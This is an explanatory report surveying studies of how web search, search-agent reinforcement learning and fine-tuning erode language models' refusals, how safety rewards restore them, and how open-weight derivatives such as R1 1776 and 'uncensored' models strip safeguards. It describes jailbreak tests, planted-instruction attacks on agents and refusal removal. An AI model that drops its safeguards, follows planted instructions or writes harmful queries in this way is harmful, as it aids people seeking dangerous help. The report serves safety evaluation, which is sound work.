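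### Instructions and tools

A search agent also gets a search tool and instructions on how to search. Either could affect its refusals before it reads any pages.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models and GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, as agents that searched Wikipedia or the open web. GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of one set of harmful requests when it answered alone, 85% when it could search Wikipedia, and 85% or 89% when it could search the open web, depending on the software. The open models' refusal rates also fell, in most cases by more.

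Fewer refusals didn't always make responses much more harmful. On the same requests, Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell from 98% to between 86% and 88%, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to between 4.81 and 4.88 out of 5, so many of the answers that replaced refusals must have been fairly safe. On the other harmful set, GPT-4o-mini's safety score fell further, from 4.59 to about 4.0 or 4.1.

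For Llama-3.2-3B, retrieving a single document caused most of the drop. Retrieving ten documents at a time and searching over several rounds added only slightly to it. Yu and colleagues concluded that the presence of retrieved material matters more than its amount or quality. They suggest that instructions to "retrieve and answer" lead the model to treat a harmful request as a research task. But they didn't test random documents, which made models safer in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment, so the content of the documents probably matters more than Yu and colleagues concluded.

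Yu and colleagues also tried safety instructions that told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards. They describe the benefit as limited, but it varied a lot. On the second harmful set, the instructions raised the refusal rate of one open-web version of Llama-3.2-3B from 61% to 82%, the same as without search. In the same setup, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose only from 63% to 68%, still below its 75% without search. A search company's system prompt could therefore restore far more of the lost refusals in some models than in others.

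Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the effect of instructions from the effect of having tools. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests in several setups. Telling a model to act as an agent, without giving it any tools, made little difference to how often it refused. When they listed available tools but told the model to reply in ordinary text, refusal rates fell in all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points. Telling the model to use the tools lowered refusal rates further.

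These tools carried out actions, some of them harmful, so a search engine might have a weaker effect. The scoring also differed, which may have affected the size of the drop. A judge read the answers in the setups without tools, while a program looked for tool calls in the setups with them.

Rodríguez and colleagues could tell from a model's internal activity that a request was harmful, whether or not the model had tools. But with tools, the model needed a stronger sign of harm before it refused. If search works the same way, a search product may answer a request even though its model's internal activity still shows that the request is harmful.

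Nawal and colleagues' results suggest that fetching a web page with a tool makes a model's answers more harmful than the page's text alone does. Models had an average harmfulness score of 2.66 out of 5 when they fetched a page with a tool, compared with 2.47 when the researchers pasted the same page into their input. The difference is small, and three of the eight models scored slightly lower with the tool. One of the three, Llama-3.1-8B, often produced only a tool call and no answer.

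### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used small models, and all the models Zhan and colleagues tested were released in 2024. Yu and colleagues used Gemma models from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters to test whether the problem goes away as models get bigger, as Qwen-2.5-14B's results as an agent might suggest. The bigger models were generally safer, but search still made them less safe.

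The 70-billion-parameter Llama models are the most relevant to Perplexity's Sonar, because Perplexity built its February 2025 version on Llama 3.3 70B. In An and colleagues' study, Llama-3-70B's share of unsafe answers rose from 1.8% without RAG to about 8.4% with it, by the same calculation as for Llama-3-8B. In Rodríguez and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-70B refused 89.2% of requests without tools, 71.5% with tools listed, and 60.7% when told to use them. A Llama model of Sonar's size would therefore probably refuse less often with search, even without further training by Perplexity.

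Frontier models have the same weakness to different degrees. With RAG, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to about 13%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 0.3% to about 1%. Both models are now old, but Nawal and colleagues report similar patterns in several newer closed frontier models.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) covers models that take images as well as text. In its main tests, every model's rate of failing to refuse harmful requests rose when it had tools. The average rose from 22.1% to 26.3% for commercial models and from 40.7% to 47.7% for open ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest rate without tools, went from 13.6% to 18.1%. The requests included images, and the tools weren't specifically for web search, so the figures may not carry over to a search product.

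Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out the biggest commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Other outside researchers have the same practical reason to avoid testing these models. No one seems to have directly repeated Zhan and colleagues' comparison on a current frontier assistant with live web search and its filters on.

Even so, the existing results suggest that if someone tests Sonar with search on and ChatGPT with search off, some of the difference may come from search itself. A fair comparison would have search on in both.

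## Experiments that train a model to search

Access to search can weaken a model's refusals even without retraining, so a fair test of search training has to compare two models that can both search, only one of which was trained to do so. Two research teams have done this with small open-weight models. Both found that the training can make a model less safe, though they disagree about which training method does more damage. Each team also found a way to avoid most of the damage.

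### What the training rewards

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, published the recipe that both teams adapted. For each factual question, an answer that exactly matches the reference earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise this score:

score = reward − β × drift

*Drift* (technically, KL divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty is the drift multiplied by a number, β. If the model becomes a thousand times more likely than the starting model to give a certain answer, the drift for that answer is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. With β at 0.001, the penalty is about 0.007, far smaller than the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

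This score does not reward refusals. A model that declines to answer a trivia question earns 0, the same as for a wrong answer. The software may also treat a refusal as a mistake. If the model stops without searching or marking a final answer, the software inserts an instruction to rethink, and a plain apology would trigger this.

The drift penalty protects refusals only indirectly because it is calculated on the same factual questions used for training. These questions come from public question-answering datasets and give the model little or no practice in declining harmful requests. If the model's responses to harmful requests change while its behavior on the factual questions stays close to the original, the penalty stays low.

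Jin and colleagues left retrieved text out of the training calculation, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the pages it finds. But it learned to search more often as training went on. That alone could reduce safety, given how search affects models that haven't been retrained.

Developers also have to choose a starting model. Jin and colleagues trained both instruction-tuned models and "base" models, which have not had the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In their main test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the base version averaged 43.1% accuracy across seven sets of questions, compared with 38.5% for the instruction-tuned version. The base version wasn't more accurate for every model size and training method, but a developer who looked only at accuracy could still choose a model that has had no safety training.

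### Earlier evidence from harmless fine-tuning

Researchers had reason to expect some loss of safety. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on ordinary, harmless instruction data. They sent the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

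After one pass through the harmless Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo got the worst score on 31.8% of the requests. The original model got that score on 1.8% in another part of the study, but with a different system prompt. Deliberately harmful training data did far more damage. The harmless data also weakened safeguards more in some subjects than others, so an average can hide a larger loss in one area. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the weakest.

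Qi and colleagues trained their models to imitate example answers, whereas the search recipe uses reinforcement learning. This difference may affect safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, the kind Jin and colleagues used, can improve reasoning without making a model less safe.

On the other hand, *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that training agents on harmless-looking data can leave them willing to carry out harmful tasks. Adding an opening to the agents' responses made them refuse again, so the training had probably suppressed their ability to refuse without erasing it. Search training combines checkable rewards with training as an agent, and these two results suggest opposite effects on safeguards.

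### Training for accuracy alone

Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 79,168 factual questions for 300 steps, using the Search-R1 reward with a small deduction for bad formatting. They kept the version that was most accurate on a separate set of factual questions, so a safer version from earlier in training would have had no advantage.

The experiments used two reinforcement learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward and reinforces outputs that earn a higher reward than predicted. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.

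The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B. The first three columns are harmful rates on the team's three sets of requests, and the last is accuracy on trivia questions from TriviaQA.

| Version | Redteaming Resistance | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming (disguised) | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 39.2% |
| Agent, untrained | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 45.5% |
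| Agent, trained with PPO | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% |
| Agent, trained with GRPO | 23.0% | 20.0% | 78.8% | 54.7% |

Training with PPO raised the StrongREJECT harmful rate from 27.3% to 36.3%, which is about 28 more unsafe answers across 313 requests. Training with GRPO lowered the rate to 20.0%. The two trained agents were almost equally accurate, so learning to search well doesn't have to make a model less safe, even when the reward ignores safety.

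Access to search did more harm than the training. The PPO agent's harmful rate was 22 points higher than that of the original model without search. Giving the original model a search tool accounted for 13 of those points, and the training added the other 9. The GRPO agent was also less safe than the original model without search, so a user who compared this agent with an ordinary chatbot might wrongly blame the training.

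The measured effect of PPO also depends on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, which agreed with human labels more often than the team's usual judge, the increase was 5.2 points on StrongREJECT, from 35.4% to 40.6%, and only 2.5 points on the Redteaming Resistance requests. With the usual judge, PPO weakened the safeguards of the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B more, raising its StrongREJECT result from 52.7% to 63.5%, but the team didn't report a GRPO version of that model.

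The PPO agent searched more often than the untrained agent when given harmful requests, and more of its searches were unsafe. It also refused fewer harmless questions, with its refusal rate on a test of over-refusal falling from 5.4% to 1.0%. This is consistent with a reward that never credits refusals, and suggests that the model became less likely to refuse requests in general.

GRPO's better result may be partly due to answers that said too little to be harmful. The GRPO agent's safe answers to StrongREJECT requests averaged 1.96 for helpfulness on a four-point scale, compared with 2.19 for the untrained agent. The lowest score covers both flat refusals and useless answers.

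### Refusals that survived the training

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Is Unsafe* (2025, revised 2026), Yang, Padarha and colleagues from Oxford and Harvard got a different result on ordinary harmful requests. They trained Qwen and Llama models to search and tested them on one-sentence harmful requests from four public test sets. A language model scored how firmly each answer refused and how safe it was, and the researchers converted both scores to a 0–100 scale, where higher is safer.

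With search over a local copy of Wikipedia, the trained Qwen-2.5-7B scored 92.5 for refusal, and its starting model 91.8. The trained Llama-3.2-3B scored 97.1, and its starting model 96.2. With live web search, the trained Qwen scored 91.1, and its starting model 95.8. That 4.7-point gap is hard to interpret because the starting model's score differed by 4 points between the two setups.

These refusals apparently came from the models' starting versions. When Yang and colleagues trained base versions to search, the refusal scores were only 38.5 for Qwen and 31.0 for Llama. The instruction-tuned Qwen also still turned to safer subjects after search training. For example, when asked how to launder money, it refused and then searched for the legal consequences.

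Zhan and colleagues may have found a bigger loss of safety partly because their agent was more compliant to begin with. They instructed it to support any user instruction, and it already gave unsafe answers to more than a quarter of StrongREJECT requests before training. Yang and colleagues only instructed their model to answer the question. The difference in scoring may also have contributed, because an average refusal score can stay high while a minority of answers get worse.

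Yang and colleagues also scored the search queries, and the results were less reassuring. Even on ordinary requests, 18.7% of the trained Qwen's queries were harmful with local search and 23.4% with web search. About half of the trained Llama's queries were harmful, but it rarely searched, writing only 23 queries for 299 requests with local search.

The researchers then used a diagnostic condition that got the models to search early. The query safety scores of both trained models fell by about 69%, from 72.3 to 22.7 for Qwen and from 41.3 to 12.6 for Llama.

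These drops overstate the effect of the training because they compare each trained model's scores with and without the diagnostic condition. The starting models also wrote unsafe queries under this condition. Qwen's starting model scored about 36 or 37 for query safety, and Llama's scored between 22 and 28. Training lowered query safety by roughly 10 to 15 points from those scores, and the condition itself accounts for much of the rest of the drops. This estimate may also be high, because it uses the trained models' lowest scores with local search, and they did better in some other variants of the condition.

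The training affected the model's refusals less than its search queries. In the variant where the trained model's queries were least safe, Qwen's refusal score fell from 75.3 before training to 71.8 after it. A company that checked only refusals could therefore miss most of the change.

A conference version of the study, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, reports a larger drop in query safety, 82.4%. That figure seems to use the study's earlier scale, on which 100% means falling to the level of a search-trained base model. The conference version also reports that the damage appeared after as few as 50 training steps.

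Larger models showed much the same pattern. The refusal score of a search-trained Qwen model with 14 billion parameters fell from 94.5 on ordinary requests to 77.0 under the diagnostic condition. The score of a 32-billion-parameter version fell from 96.0 to 80.8.

The automated judge was probably a little lenient, since human raters gave lower scores on a sample of answers from the trained Qwen. The judge sometimes mistook a refined search query for a refusal, and it could miss harm in neutrally worded answers.

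### How the model represents a harmful query

Yang and colleagues looked at the models' internal activity to find out what the training had changed. At each step, a model represents its state as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers averaged these points separately for harmful and harmless queries. The line between the two averages gave them a direction that tracks how harmful a query is.

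They then tested whether this direction affects what the model writes by shifting the starting Qwen's internal activity toward the harmless end while it wrote queries under the diagnostic condition. Its query safety score rose from 36.1 to 64.5, and the number of safe queries rose from 78 to 158 out of 267. The model often kept the subject but searched for a different aspect of it, such as the legal consequences of an act.

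This direction was almost unrelated to the one that controls refusal. When the researchers pushed Qwen toward refusing, the query scores also improved, but only because the model wrote the words of a refusal as its search query. Qwen seems to handle refusal and the choice of search query separately, which would explain how search training can make queries worse while leaving most refusals in place.

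As the models learned to search for answers to harmless questions, their activity moved toward the harmful end of the direction. After 200 steps, it was about 2.5 times as far along as in the starting models. This is probably because the training rewards queries that find the answer, whatever the question. When a request is harmful, the most effective query is often a close copy of it.

### Why the studies disagree about GRPO

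Zhan and colleagues found GRPO safer than PPO, while Yang and colleagues found it less safe. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

The two studies measured different things. Zhan and colleagues counted unsafe final answers to requests sent in the normal way. Yang and colleagues based their case largely on the diagnostic condition and the safety of search queries. A model can write less safe queries and still refuse in its final answer, so GRPO could have made the queries less safe in one study and the answers safer in the other.

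The drift penalties also differed. Zhan and colleagues found GRPO unstable and raised β to 0.05, five times its value for PPO. They give these values for their safety-trained versions and probably used them for the accuracy-only versions too. Yang and colleagues used 0.001 for both algorithms in their main runs. With β at 0.05, the penalty for the thousandfold change in the earlier example would be about 0.35 instead of 0.007. The two algorithms apply the penalty at different points, so these values aren't strictly comparable, but the higher β probably kept Zhan and colleagues' GRPO agent much closer to its starting model.

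Zhan and colleagues also restrained the model with a penalty that applies when certain words it has written become less likely. They took this remedy from *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which found that long, improbable wrong answers can dominate GRPO training and send it into a downward spiral. The penalty may have preserved some of the starting model's refusals.

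Yang and colleagues allowed their GRPO models up to four searches per question, compared with two for PPO. A wrong answer in the right format still earned a reward of 0.2, or 0.3 if the retrieved pages contained the correct answer. This reward scheme directly encouraged queries that find what the user asked for. But it applied to both algorithms, so it may better explain why queries got worse in general than why PPO and GRPO differed.

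Chance could also have played a part, because Yang and colleagues trained each version only once. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model with both algorithms under the same drift penalty and search limit, then score both its queries and its answers. For now, a company's use of PPO or GRPO is weak evidence about whether its model is safe.

### Adding safety to the reward

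Zhan and colleagues' remedy was to train search and safety together. They mixed 12,204 harmful requests into the factual questions, so that about 13% of the training examples were harmful. The factual questions kept the same reward as before. For a harmful request, the reward in the PPO version was:

reward = 0.5 × (answer score + 0.01 × query score)

A safe answer scores from 1 to 4, depending on how helpful it is, and an unsafe one scores −1.5. Each safe query scores 1 and each unsafe query scores −3.5. Later queries count for less, with the second multiplied by 0.9 and the third by 0.81. Bad formatting also lowers the score.

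Suppose the model writes two safe queries and then a safe answer with a helpfulness of 3. It earns:

0.5 × (3 + 0.01 × (1 + 0.9)) ≈ 1.51

If it writes one unsafe query and then an unsafe answer, it earns:

0.5 × (−1.5 + 0.01 × (−3.5)) ≈ −0.77

A flat refusal without a search has a helpfulness of 1 and earns 0.5. The model therefore earns more by refusing than by giving a harmful answer, and still more by offering safe help.

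With this reward, Qwen-2.5-7B's harmful rate on StrongREJECT was 0.2%, compared with 36.3% after training for accuracy alone. On the disguised requests, the rate fell from 87.3% to 1.9%. Accuracy stayed at 54.9% on TriviaQA and rose slightly on the other two sets of factual questions. The model was also far safer than the original Qwen without search. With GRPO, the reward lowered the StrongREJECT rate from 20.0% to 0.5%.

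The smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, improved less. Its harmful rate on StrongREJECT fell from 63.5% to 15.0%, which is about half its rate without search or extra training. It still gave unsafe answers to 48.9% of the disguised requests.

The 0.2% figure is probably too low. The same judge, gpt-oss-20b, scored the answers during training and in the final test, so the model may have learned what that judge accepts. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers instead, the harmful rate still fell sharply, from 40.6% to 5.9% on StrongREJECT and from 91.5% to 15.7% on the disguised requests.

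Zhan and colleagues also removed parts of the reward to see which ones mattered. The table shows the StrongREJECT results for the 7B model trained with PPO, as scored by gpt-oss-20b.

| Training reward | Harmful rate | Helpfulness of safe answers | Requests that led to a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 36.3% | 2.24 | 68.6% |
| Full combined reward | 0.2% | 2.65 | 4.9% |
| Without the query score | 5.8% | 2.36 | 27.9% |
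| Without the helpfulness score | 1.6% | 1.70 | 19.9% |
| Without either | 0.2% | 1.61 | 1.4% |

The simplest version, which scored answers only as safe or unsafe, was as safe here as the full one. But it rarely searched, and its answers were much less helpful, so it probably relied more on flat refusals. The query score mattered when the reward also counted helpfulness. Without the query score, the model was rewarded for fuller answers but got no direct feedback on its search queries.

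The query score had an effect even though it changed the reward by less than 0.02 in both worked examples, possibly because training applies it at the end of the query. The model then gets feedback on the query itself, instead of having to learn from the final answer that an earlier search was a mistake.

The remedy made the model somewhat more cautious with harmless questions. It refused 12.1% of them on the over-refusal test, compared with 5.4% for the untrained agent. Without the helpfulness score, the rate was 27.3%. Some of the refusals counted in the 12.1% were debatable, because the questions were ambiguous and the model declined part of the request while offering safe alternatives.

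Filters achieved much less. They had helped the accuracy-trained 7B agent only a little, and the results for the 3B version were similar. Blocking unsafe queries lowered the 3B agent's StrongREJECT harmful rate from 63.5% to 55.3%, and removing unsafe documents lowered it only to 62.1%. Filters don't restore the model's weakened refusals, so it can still answer from what it already knows when a query is blocked, or turn harmless pages into a harmful answer.

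Adding safety examples doesn't always work this well. Qi and colleagues mixed 250 to 1,000 safety examples into harmless fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of answers with the worst score fell from 31.8% to about 20%, and adding more examples didn't reliably help. Qi and colleagues suggest that imitating a few refusals can't fully replace the reinforcement learning that made the original model safe. Zhan and colleagues used many more safety examples and scored the model's own answers, which may be why their method worked better.

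### Penalizing harmful queries during training

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the damage without any harmful training examples. They used the direction they had found inside the model and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a query leaned toward the harmful end:

reward = task reward − 16 × lean

*Lean* is 0 for a query on the harmless side and rises as the query's internal representation points more toward the harmful end. About one in ten of Qwen's harmless training queries fell slightly on the harmful side, with an average lean of about 0.04. The penalty for these queries was about 0.64, a large share of the reward for a correct answer. Qwen adapted quickly, and by step 50 fewer than 1% of its queries received a penalty.

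Under the diagnostic condition, Qwen trained this way scored 39.7 for query safety, up from 37.0 for its starting model, and Llama scored 24.8, up from 22.5. Accuracy on factual questions hardly changed. A penalty based on a random direction had no effect, so the benefit came from the direction the researchers had found.

This remedy has a narrower aim than Zhan and colleagues'. It keeps search training from making queries worse but doesn't fix the starting model's weaknesses, and a score of 39.7 out of 100 is still poor. Yang and colleagues also tested it under the same condition they had used to find the problem, so it may work less well in other situations.

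Neither team found that search training inevitably makes a model less safe. The usual reward creates the risk because it measures whether answers are correct, not how the model handles harmful requests. The size of the safety loss varied with the algorithm, the starting model and the test method. A better reward could prevent most of the loss.

Neither team tested a commercial search-tuned model. The largest model in either study had 32 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the Llama model behind Perplexity's February 2025 version of Sonar. Perplexity may also have trained its model differently. These experiments are a good reason to check whether Sonar lost some of its safety training, but they can't show that it did.

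## Studies of modified open-weight models

Search training is only one way to alter a downloaded model. People have published thousands of modified versions for very different purposes, so knowing only that someone has modified a model is little help in judging its safety.

### Three kinds of derivative

Some people modify a model to make it better at an ordinary job, such as writing code or searching the web. This can unintentionally weaken its refusals, as it did in some of the search-training experiments. Others object to one restriction and try to remove it while keeping the rest. Still others want a model that refuses nothing, and anyone with enough technical skill can remove most refusals from a downloaded model.

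A modified model may not behave as its maker intended. Removing one restriction may accidentally remove others, and a model advertised as refusing nothing may still refuse many requests. Identifying which refusals changed requires comparing the modified model with the original. No such comparison has been published for the best-known derivative from a search company.

### R1 1776 and political censorship

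In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors. Ollama's download page for *r1-1776* gives an example in which a user asks how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. DeepSeek-R1 recited the government's position on Taiwan instead of answering.

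*R1dacted* (2025) sorts these responses into two types: stock answers that praise China and flat refusals. Both come without the model's usual reasoning. The behavior persisted when people ran the model on their own computers, so it came from the weights and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer these questions and released the result as R1 1776. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity collected 40,000 prompts about them, paired each with a factual answer, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. It then tested several models on about 1,000 prompts, with a mix of human and AI judges:

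| Model | Share of sensitive prompts censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 5% |
| o3-mini | about 1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| R1 1776 | 0% |

Perplexity designed this test itself, and it may count some ordinary caution as censorship, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to train Claude to follow Chinese rules. Still, the drop from 85% to 0% is too large to be explained by ordinary caution alone. R1 1776 also kept its reasoning ability, scoring 79.8% on competition mathematics problems, compared with 80.96% for the original.

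Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes these tests of censorship and reasoning but gives no results for harmful requests. This is a serious gap because political and safety refusals can use the same words, and a model that now discusses the Tiananmen Square protests may no longer refuse to help someone build a weapon. The training data covered only political topics, so it may not have affected safety refusals, but Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken them.

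*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an independent check. The researchers built a program that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss, and ran it on a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 derived from Llama 3.3 70B. They made a few requests about each topic and counted it as refused if the model declined at least half of them.

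Perplexity's 70B model no longer censored political topics. But when Rager and colleagues ran a compressed copy, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory, some refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions came back. The training had apparently suppressed the censorship without fully erasing it. Many people run compressed copies, so tests of the original may not apply to the model they use.

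R1 1776 appears to have kept many of its refusals on other subjects. Like Llama 3.3, it declined requests about cybersecurity, human trafficking, harassment and fraud, although these results may be for the compressed copy. This is mildly reassuring, but a list of refused topics doesn't show how often the model gives harmful answers, and a model that declines most requests about fraud may still answer the most harmful one.

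A harmful answer from R1 1776 wouldn't show that Perplexity had weakened the model's safeguards, because the original DeepSeek-R1 already gave harmful answers to some requests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested R1 on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and found that it gave harmful answers to 58.8% of those about misinformation. R1 also answered a substantial number about cybercrime and about chemical and biological weapons. Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller model from Google, answered 3.6% of the weapons requests and refused everything else.

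DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also reports that R1 did much worse than other models on HarmBench, but attributes this to the benchmark's questions about intellectual property. It describes R1's safety as otherwise comparable to that of other frontier models.

R1 1776 also isn't evidence about search training, because Perplexity's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as an offline chat model that does not search the web. Perplexity offered it to other companies through its API alongside the Sonar models, and UiPath's *Release notes* still listed it as supported in July 2025.

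The weights of R1 1776 have spread well beyond Perplexity. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counted 57,030 downloads in one month in late 2025. By then, other people had published 11 fine-tuned versions and 12 compressed ones. Ollama showed about 405,500 downloads in June 2026. If someone found a safety problem in the model, Perplexity could publish a corrected version but couldn't recall these copies.

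### How many derivatives refuse less

Researchers have counted thousands of models whose makers set out to remove refusals, though the totals depend on what counts as a model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. Each had an average of 15,461 downloads, which gives a total of:

11,598 × 15,461 ≈ 179 million downloads

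One person or automated system can download a model many times, so 179 million downloads doesn't mean 179 million people. Downloads were also spread very unevenly across the models, which the average doesn't show. The tenth most downloaded model had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten together had at least about 26 million. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the models as unsuitable for some audiences.

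For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs, which also tested Fable's safeguards, searched Hugging Face for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies. Most of the copies were compressed to run on ordinary computers. Makers published about 89 originals a month until October 2025 and about 338 a month after that.

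Copies make these models hard to remove. One account that had published 936 of them has disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of those models still circulate. However, three accounts made 52% of all the copies, so a website that wanted to slow their spread could start with those accounts.

Neither total measures how the models behave. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to classify the models, mostly from their names and descriptions, and did not check GPT-5's accuracy against human labels. It cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj, which profiled 8,608 such models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. If that figure is about right, models advertised as having no limits still refuse about a quarter of unsafe requests.

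It is also unclear how much harm modified models do. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended these models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or hacking. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and the biggest group was general chatbots.

The makers of these derivatives removed the refusals on purpose, so a study that averaged the derivatives' results with those of search-tuned models would make the search-tuned models' safeguards look weaker than they are.

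### How safe the starting models are

A modified model starts with the safeguards of the model it was built from, and some open-weight models have weak safeguards before anyone modifies them. For *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models and compared them with two closed models, including GPT-5. It ran the study some time after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

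ADL wrote 10 prompts about antisemitism, extremism, weapons and similar subjects, and sent each one to every model 10 times, for 1,700 responses. Software then searched the responses for telltale phrases. It measured how often a model refused, how often it used an evasive opening such as a claim to be educational, and how often it produced harmful content. ADL combined these into a "guardrail score":

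score = a × refusal rate + b × (1 − evasion rate) + (1 − a − b) × (1 − harmful rate)

The weights a and b varied by prompt, and refusal counted more for the most dangerous prompts. ADL left gpt-oss-20b out of most results because it refused nearly everything, which gave it a score of 99 out of 100. Among the other models, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, at 84, and Google's Gemma-3 scored lowest, at 57.

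OpenAI's closed GPT-4o scored 94. It refused 82% of the time and produced no harmful content by this measure, while Phi-4 refused 63% of the time. But the newer GPT-5 scored 75, below Phi-4, and 26% of its responses contained harmful content.

The formula helps explain GPT-5's result. Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 0.2 (invented values). A model that refuses everything scores 1. A model that never refuses but always redirects the user to something harmless scores:

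0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5

The score penalizes safe completions even when the answers are good. The search for harmful words makes this worse, because an answer explaining why a stereotype is false may contain the same words as one promoting it. ADL acknowledges both problems and says people also reviewed some responses.

The results for individual prompts are easier to interpret. The models gave harmful content 68% of the time when asked about untraceable guns and silencers, and 44% of the time when asked for the locations of synagogues and nearby gun shops. Most of the addresses were wrong, but the models had still failed to refuse. ADL concluded that its findings call into question the use of open models for anything except safety research and building tools. Ten prompts are too few to support such a broad conclusion, especially since one closed model did worse than the best open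 one.

In larger tests in September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, which is a way of presenting a request to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528, an updated R1, responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their data.

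CAISI published these results with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that American AI "dominates", so it had a political reason to stress the gap. But a difference of 94% to 8% is very large. The difference between open and closed models probably doesn't fully explain it, since one of the American models, gpt-oss, was open-weight.

R1-0528 also illustrates how little political censorship has to do with safety. It answered nearly all of the malicious requests under the jailbreak, yet CAISI called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested. CAISI made that assessment in November 2025, when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English, but CAISI published no results on how the model handled harmful requests.

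Later tests gave more mixed results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused on 10 tasks that asked it to work through writing an exploit step by step and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did.

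In those safeguard tests, the American models had their public filters on, while the Chinese models had none, as they would if a company downloaded them and added nothing. The results fairly represent what a careless host would offer, but they can't show how much of the gap comes from safety training rather than the filters.

In July 2026, the British and American institutes compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with American models whose filters they had switched off to measure ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, so its lower score reflects lower ability. The test can't rank the models' safeguards, because the American models' filters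 were off.

### Testing the worst case before release

Developers who publish a model's weights can expect someone to try to remove its refusals, so testing only the released version can understate the risk. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made altered versions of the larger gpt-oss model before OpenAI released it in August 2025, to see how dangerous it could become.

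The team reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% while keeping its general abilities. The team then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

In biology, the altered model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's internal tests and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. Most of its improvement came from no longer refusing and from using a web browser. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped, and every version scored below o3.

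OpenAI assessed whether the altered model reached "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. A safety group inside OpenAI reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach that level. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so it judged that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the existing risk.

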